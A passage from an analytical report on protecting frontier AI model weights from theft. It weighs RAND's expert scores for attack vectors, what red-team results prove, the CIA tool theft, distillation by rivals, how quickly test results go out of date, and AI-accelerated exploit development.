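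The experts then estimated each class's chance of success with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND collected first estimates, showed the experts draft scores and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so after discarding views that known cases contradicted, RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion.

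A few of the scores show where extra resources make the most difference:

| Attack | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading state groups | Highest-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees, for example by phishing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting software that the owner hasn't patched | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
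| Having a large stock of flaws that no defender knows about | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The experts estimated these scores without testing the 38 attacks on a lab. They imagined an average technology company with only SL1 defences, which is probably weaker than any leading lab today. They also counted an attack as a success if it merely brought the thief closer to the weights, so a score of 5 for phishing doesn't mean that a phishing campaign has an 80% chance of stealing a model.

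The scores also depend on which experts RAND chose. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists and only two specialised in insider threats. The interviewees disagreed most about what states can do, as they did about the security levels. Their opinions also varied much more on spies, break-ins and suppliers than on ordinary hacking. The scores that rise most steeply in the table are therefore among the least certain.

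RAND suspects the assessment understates the threat. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but it is plausible because such operations are designed to stay secret.

### What the weights are worth to a thief

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that a thief avoids tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, plus months of work by a world-class team. If a theft saves $200 million and the operation costs $10 million, which is RAND's upper limit for a leading state group, the operation breaks even at a 5% chance of success.

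On the same terms, a $1 billion operation would lose money even if it were certain to work. A state would have to value the model at more than it cost to train, perhaps for military use or to catch up with a rival. The operation might also cost the state much less than $1 billion because, as RAND points out, states reuse tools and access across many operations. The case for the largest attacks thus depends on how much strategic value states see in AI, which is harder to estimate than the cost of training.

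The value of a typical agency network is spread over thousands of mailboxes and databases, and an intruder gains a little from each. Once the easy systems run out, it often makes sense to move to another agency. Someone stealing model weights gains almost nothing until the file is nearly complete, so a thief who is one system away from it after nine months has a strong reason to continue. The thief also has few other targets, although one who would accept any frontier model can still pick the lab with the worst security.

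### What a red team's result proves

Most red teams are much smaller than the attackers a lab worries about. Two testers took over one of the weapon systems in GAO's review within a day, while the leading state group RAND describes has 100 people working for a year. The testers' success is strong evidence of weakness, because the state group could almost certainly do the same. If the testers had failed, that would have been little evidence that the state group would fail too.

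Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. A failed attack can still change the odds that a system is secure.

Imagine 100 labs of three types. A small red team attacks each lab for 12 weeks, and later a state willing to spend years attacks each one too. The numbers are made up.

| Type of lab | Number of labs | Red team's chance of success | State's chance of success |
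|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 80% | 95% |
| Middling | 50 | 10% | 80% |
| Strong | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before any test, the state has an 80% chance of success against a lab picked at random. On average, the red team would get into 37 labs, 32 of them weak and 5 middling. The state's chance of success against one of those 37 is 93%.

The red team fails at the other 63 labs, of which 8 are weak, 45 middling and 10 strong. The share of weak labs falls from 40% to 13%, which is reassuring about ordinary criminals. But the state's chance of success falls only from 80% to 72%, because most of these labs are middling, and the state can still beat middling labs.

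The result depends heavily on the middling labs. If half the labs were weak and half were strong, a failed test would cut the state's chance from about 58% to 33%. Middling labs seem realistic, though, because outside reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, meaning they can stop many criminals but not leading states.

A successful test proves only that the part the testers reached was weak. A team that takes over a lab's email has not shown that it could copy the weights, although it has probably made the next step easier. When testers fail, the result is more informative the more closely they resemble the real attacker. That is a good reason for labs aiming for SL4 to use testers with intelligence experience, as RAND advises.

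### A theft from the CIA

Governments also hold single assets of extreme value, such as signing keys, weapon designs and hacking tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools belonging to the CIA. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen them about a year earlier, in the largest data loss in the agency's history. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA officer, to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*).

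The tools were on a software development network separate from the agency's main one. Users shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and removable drives had no effective controls. Nobody monitored what users did. Yet the network was officially certified and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security", which is a description that would worry the security team at any research company.

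The CIA learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks' announcement. Its task force admitted that if the thief had quietly given the data to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known. The task force could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes had been taken.

The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never obtained the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. A frontier model's weights are roughly that size, so the case offers some support for using size as a defence. That support is modest because the task force based its conclusion partly on what WikiLeaks had chosen to publish.

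The theft weakens the idea that labs differ from government in having so much value concentrated in one target. It also shows that an organisation that employs hacking experts can still neglect ordinary precautions around its own extremely valuable assets. But this lesson comes from the investigation of a real theft, whereas the published red-team results mostly concern broader networks. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well government protects its most valuable secrets.

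### Secrets outside the file

Part of a lab's value also lies outside its weights, in algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. According to RAND's later report on these insights, they halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. RAND points out that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But the technique is useful only to someone who has enough chips, data and engineers, or who can sell it to someone who does.

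RAND based this assessment on a 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. It raised the number of attack vectors to 44. The new ones include former employees, people who draw secrets out of staff in conversation, and strangers reading over a researcher's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They considered human spying the most serious threat.

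Known thefts also fit the view that thieves have targets other than weights. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google while working there in 2022 and 2023. Toner notes that much of it concerned Google's AI chips, and that his was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs.

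This makes the single-prize argument weaker for a lab as a whole than for its weights. A thief who wants know-how can collect it piece by piece from many people and documents, much as an intruder does in an agency network. The government's findings about shared folders, excessive access and old accounts apply closely to that kind of theft, even if the weights are well protected.

### Learning from a model's answers

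A rival may be able to use distillation instead of breaking in. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Their terms forbid competitors from doing it, but competitors can get around the ban with false accounts and intermediaries.

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, and this significantly reduced the time and money they needed to train their own.

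How much distillation helps is disputed. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, had told the Senate five months earlier that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She relied on public information, whereas the agencies may have secret evidence. But some of the dates in their advisory are puzzling. It says DeepSeek had used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, even though R1 came out early that year and GPT-5 wasn't released until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the public text isn't enough to determine how much distillation contributed to the models.

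If distillation cheaply gives a commercial rival most of what it wants, the rival should be willing to pay for a theft only what the stolen weights would add. They could still add a lot, because distillation doesn't copy the whole model, as Toner stresses, and it works only on models the rival can query. A state that wants an unreleased model still has to steal it. The agencies also recommend that labs detect distillation and subtly degrade their answers to suspected accounts. If that works, theft will become more attractive again.

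Distillation also shows how expert scores can become outdated. In 2024 RAND gave leading state groups only a 20–40% chance of success with it, but warned that the method could change very rapidly. RAND was asking whether distillation would help someone obtain or mimic the weights, which is a harder test than whether it improves a rival's product. Even so, nobody should treat a two-year-old score as a current estimate.

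### Guarding a small target

Concentrating the value in one set of weights also helps defenders. Most work with a model doesn't require anyone to read the whole file of weights, because researchers and customers can send requests through software that returns only answers. A lab can therefore spend heavily on protecting a few systems instead of spreading the money over its entire network. An agency can't lock away all its email in the same way, because thousands of people need to read it.

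RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* takes this idea much further. It proposes special buildings for running finished models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The tradeoff is limited connectivity and fixed software, which may be tolerable for running a finished model but would be very awkward for researchers who change their code every day.

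When the weights are in one file, a thief will put more effort into stealing them, but the lab can also concentrate its defences on that file. Which effect is larger depends on how many copies the lab keeps and how many people can access them. If a lab protects one copy very well but leaves another on a less protected research server, the thief has just as much reason to attack and can steal the easier copy.

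### Insiders, buildings and suppliers

Which government findings deserve the most attention depends on how determined the thief is. Weak passwords and unpatched servers remain important because they let in attackers of every size. But a state that finds neither can turn to methods too slow or expensive to use on an ordinary target.

The clearest example is planting an insider, which may take years. Few agency mailboxes would justify that effort, but a frontier model might. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and the CIA's loss shows what one employee can do on an unmonitored network. The government's published tests are a weak guide to this threat, because the accounts of CISA's tests describe phishing and software flaws, not bribery or planted employees. One safeguard is Anthropic's two-person rule for access to its weights. For a lab that has to withstand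 leading state groups, RAND also suggests compulsory holidays and rotating duties, so that colleagues can notice irregularities while the usual person is away.

Physical access also matters more. RAND's 2024 report mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The experts thought a crime syndicate had a 60–80% chance of success with similar planted devices. They thought defeating a guarded site's access controls was much harder, and likely only for a state's highest-priority operations. The Pentagon's close-access missions, which found ways into networks from inside several facilities, are therefore more relevant to a lab than their small number suggests.

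Criminals as well as states can compromise a lab's suppliers. A patient attacker can break into a company that the lab already trusts and wait for an opportunity, and the lab's red team usually has no right to test that company. For the most sensitive research, RAND proposes buying equipment for separate projects through separate channels, so that one compromised supplier can't expose them all. Few companies would accept that cost unless they expected a state to spend years attacking them.

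## How long a test result stays true when systems change quickly

Any test result describes a network as it was on certain dates, and becomes less accurate as the network changes. A state that spends two years trying to get into a lab may end up attacking machines installed after the lab's last red-team test. A result can also go out of date while the network stays the same, because attackers learn new methods.

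### Decades for a weapon, months for a lab

Some military systems change very slowly. According to DOT&E, the Air Force put the current control software for the GPS satellites into service in 2007. The Pentagon ordered a replacement in 2010 and expected it by early 2016, but the Space Force did not accept it from the contractor until July 2025. The existing software was 18 years old when DOT&E funded a cyber assessment of it in March 2025. A flaw in such a system can remain for years if nobody repairs it, as happened in several weapon programmes.

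Other weapons now change faster. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* cites Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, whose software the Navy updated at sea in 2024. Such updates are useful only if someone can test them quickly.

Labs change even faster. xAI said it built its first large cluster in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 and doubled it in another 92. OpenAI added or announced cloud capacity from four new suppliers in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Access arrangements also change. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists, in April 2026 and a successor three weeks later. Each such release requires decisions about who may use the model and for what.

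Labs don't publish how much of their infrastructure they replace, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a lab replaces a tenth of its remaining tested components each month, about 28% (0.9¹²) will be left after a year.

| Share replaced each month | Still in place after three months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 70% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 2% |

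The EU's compulsory bank tests are normally no more than three years apart. At the fastest rate of change in the table, almost nothing the testers examined would remain after three years.

The calculation assumes that the lab replaces components at random, which is unrealistic. Engineers replace the components they are working on and leave the ones they have forgotten, so the surviving 28% would probably include many neglected machines. Labs also add machines without removing old ones. If a lab doubled its number of machines in a year and kept all the old ones, last year's test would have covered only half of the lab's current machines.

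A passed test goes out of date faster than a failed one, because a known flaw stays until someone removes it, while one careless change can create a new way in. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab makes 100 changes a month and each has a 0.1% chance of creating a serious vulnerability. The lab then has only a 30% chance of going a year without one.

Outsiders also get the results late. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 came out on 16 March 2026, according to SatNews' *Pentagon Report* (2026), so the tests it covers were by then 5 to 17 months old.

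### What expires and what lasts

A particular flaw is gone once someone fixes it or unplugs the machine. The habit that produced it can survive several generations of equipment. Most of the government's findings contain some of each:

| What the testers found | What makes that finding expire | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A web server without a patch | Installing the patch | Slow patching elsewhere |
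| Powerful accounts with passwords over eight years old | Changing the passwords | Nobody has the job of reviewing access |
| An alert that nobody read | The alert's own relevance passes in days | Too many alerts, or too few people to read them |
| A filter that recorded attacks without blocking them | Correcting the setting | Nobody checks that repairs work |

The age of the evidence supports this distinction. GAO's weapon tests ran from 2012 to 2017, and CISA published the results of its latest two tests in 2026. Much of the software must have changed in between, yet both sets of results include default passwords and warnings that staff ignored. Similarly, DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that years of assessments had confirmed the zero-trust assumption that intruders are already inside.

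Evidence from real break-ins supports this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, during 2025. It reports that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". Mandiant sells help with such failures, but it also sells protection against AI-driven attacks, so it had no obvious reason to play down AI's role.

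Habits do change, though. In the same investigations, victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. A lab could improve just as quickly if it hired a good head of security, or get worse if it doubled its staff and trained the newcomers badly. A finding about habits therefore needs rechecking too, but probably every year or two instead of every few weeks.

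### A Pentagon programme with the same problem

The Space Force's Space Command and Control programme develops software for tracking objects in orbit and directing the defence of satellites. The Air Force cancelled an earlier effort in 2018, when it was three years late and $139 million over budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*. The new programme began in 2019 as a trial of a faster method, in which developers release improvements continually and build security work into the process. It aimed to retire an old tracking system by 2022, but that system was still running at the end of fiscal 2025.

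Frequent releases complicate testing because testers need to know which version they are testing. The programme kept its software baseline stable before and throughout an operational test in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E considered the data adequate for judging progress. The programme then upgraded the system and put it through a trial period before the Space Force accepted the system's main component, ATLAS, in September 2025, so the accepted version was not quite the one tested.

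The cyber testing went worse. DOT&E found shortcomings in the programme's draft plan for a fiscal 2025 adversarial assessment and never received a revised one. The programme ran an assessment anyway, using the unapproved plan. It did not intend to run an adversarial assessment in fiscal 2026, although it promised to seek approval for the next one. DOT&E said it had too little data to judge how well the system would survive an attack. It plans to combine the next adversarial assessment with a cooperative one from fiscal 2024, which will be at least two years old by then.

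Paperwork and timing seem to have caused this delay more than the technical difficulty of testing changing software. A lab doesn't have to satisfy DOT&E, so it could start a test sooner, but it also has nobody who would publicly report that its test plan was inadequate.

DOT&E recommended more government-led cyber tests as part of major releases, including tests of the programme's deployment pipeline, the automated system that builds, checks and installs new versions of software. This is good advice for a lab as well. The pipeline usually changes less often than the software passing through it, so a test of it should stay valid for longer. Testing the pipeline also matters because an intruder who controls it can tamper with every later release.

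Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, has a similar problem with the collection of systems its operators use. DOT&E said that adequate testing would require the command to test regularly and invest in places to do so. DOT&E had too little data to make even a preliminary judgement of the collection as a whole.

The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* explains that, under Pentagon policy, systems already in service need new cyber tests when their software, hardware or mission changes. Applied strictly, this would keep a programme with weekly releases in constant testing, so someone has to decide which changes require a new test. An AI lab would clearly need to retest after adopting a new cloud provider or adding a new way to access the model weights, but not after redesigning a menu.

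### Testing that keeps up

Automatic checks are the cheapest way to keep up with change. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, long relied on annual assessments and written security plans that often ran to more than 800 pages. It now wants security checks built into engineering, because waiting for a later audit "simply takes too long and costs too much". A pilot version of its new rules, *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required providers to check the security of machine-based resources every seven or three days, depending on the level of approval, and of everything else every three months.

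A check has to show both that a control is switched on and that it works. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of the rules launched in June, gives the example of a firewall, where the provider confirms the settings and then shows that the firewall is blocking traffic. A weekly check like this would probably have exposed the filter that one infrastructure operator had set to record attacks but not block them.

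Automatic checks find only the failures somebody thought to look for. A persistent red team can look for others, and because it stays for months, it can test a new system the week it goes live. The Pentagon set aside money in fiscal 2020 for DOT&E to expand such operations, but a shortage of red-team staff has held them back. The skills in demand have also changed. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the fiscal 2025 report, calls for testers who understand cloud systems and the use of AI in both attack and defence.

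Joint exercises, or purple teaming, help the defenders keep up. In a typical exercise:

1. The attackers announce a technique and use it.
2. The defenders say what they saw, if anything.
3. The two sides work out why an alert was missing, and the defenders change a sensor or a detection rule.
4. The attackers repeat the technique, often with a small variation, to find out whether the change works.

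The attackers can then save the technique as a script, which the lab can rerun after every major release to check whether the attack still works. Sharing information also saves scarce experts time, since the defenders don't have to reconstruct the attack from a report written months later.

Defenders who know an attack is coming can't show how long they would take to notice a real one. CISA's long tests of federal agencies deal with this by starting in secret and ending with testers and defenders working together. That order seems right for a lab too, because it can measure how well its defenders detect attacks before working with the testers to improve detection.

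DOT&E also suggests that the Pentagon might test digital copies of its cyber systems while the originals stay in use. A lab could use a copy to try attacks that are too risky for a live training run. But like any test environment, a copy becomes outdated, and testers can learn little from it about the real system unless engineers update both together.

### Fewer old machines, more hurried ones

Rapid change helps a lab in some ways. The lab has few machines like the agency's old Solaris servers, and it replaces many flawed components before an attacker finds them. Its engineers can also fix problems quickly, as OpenAI did after Hacktron's report.

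On the other hand, new systems bring new mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to publish it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. None of the published descriptions involves old equipment. All three cases involved new products or the publicity around them, though this doesn't establish that haste was the cause.

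The software used to build AI systems is young too, and attackers are already exploiting it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 28 flaws in AI products for which evidence of attacks was first found in the first half of the year. Garrity's firm, VulnCheck, saw attackers exploit ten of these flaws on its decoy servers. In one case, they broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and collected login details that were probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It is not publicly known whether the labs use the same products internally.

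AI-written code can let a lab repair a flaw in an afternoon, but it can also produce changes faster than people can read them. If AI reviews the changes too, a weakness in the reviewing model could let the same mistake through many times. For a lab, then, findings about old equipment deserve less weight than they had in government, and findings about wrong settings and unchecked changes deserve more.

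### Attackers who need less time

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes. They then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Defenders have to install the patch before attackers finish the exploit.

Several firms measure it and get different results. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's averages from 2018 onward. Google's figures for 2026 come from Greig (2026), in *Google*.

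| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | 1 day before the patch (2024); about 7 days before it (2025) | Help Net Security |
| Median time from publication of a flaw to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.93% (2025) | 23.43% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
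| Number of different flaws exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) | Greig |
| New flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | Greig |

Some patches may still come in time even though the averages are negative. A single flaw that spies used for 200 days before anyone else knew about it lowers the average a lot but barely changes the median. All the measures of speed also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. The safest reading is that attackers are getting faster, but how much faster depends on the measure.

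Garrity was sceptical about AI's role. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited only 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had also stayed level, at roughly 200. But his data ends in June 2026, and some of the clearest cases came later.

In May, Google described what SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for an unknown flaw. The criminals' mistakes probably spoiled that attack. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes a much more successful attack on 31 August, by someone who was probably a Russian speaker. The attacker used AI to write and test exploits for PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The preparations included a practice network with its own central directory. The campaign hit 440 installations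 in 48 countries, and at one point it hit 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

Ezra and Zhang (2026) add in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that the flaws had been public for only four days, and that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in less than four hours. The attacker used a cheap AI model with openly available weights, so no company could have cut off access. The article appeared in an investment firm's newsletter, and investors may gain from alarm about security, but GreyNoise's observations support its main point.

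In November, Google reported finding an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). Attackers may no longer even need a patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix, knowing only roughly what the flaw concerned.

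### Reading results from before 2025

Red teams working before 2025 didn't have today's AI agents. Their successful break-ins are still good evidence, because an attacker with better tools could presumably do the same wherever the weakness remains. Their failures are weaker evidence that a network is secure now, since a network that withstood a three-month test in 2022 may have done so because writing a new exploit took longer than the test.

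Slow repairs now look more dangerous than they once did. The federal agency that CISA tested in 2023 left a web server unpatched for three months, but the PaperCut attacker needed only four days from disclosure. CISA has tightened its advice accordingly, and Garrity notes that a recent directive calls for patching within as little as three days in the most urgent cases. OpenAI's 14-hour repair of its login flaw would meet that deadline, although one quick repair doesn't show that a lab is always that fast.

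The way intruders usually get in has also changed. CISA's teams relied heavily on phishing emails, but these accounted for only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to Kutscher. Phishing by telephone accounted for 11%. In these calls, the attacker often persuades an IT help desk to let them past multifactor authentication. A lab that passed an email phishing test in 2023 learned little from it about whether its help desk would stop such a caller.

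Findings about patient intruders have stayed true much longer. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days, and those using one backdoor stayed for nearly 400. The agency that kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days would still be unable to trace how such an intruder got in.

AI also can't speed up every part of a theft. An agent may find the weights in hours instead of weeks, but it can't send them out faster than the connection allows. A working limit on outgoing traffic therefore keeps much of its value against faster attackers if someone notices the transfer in time.
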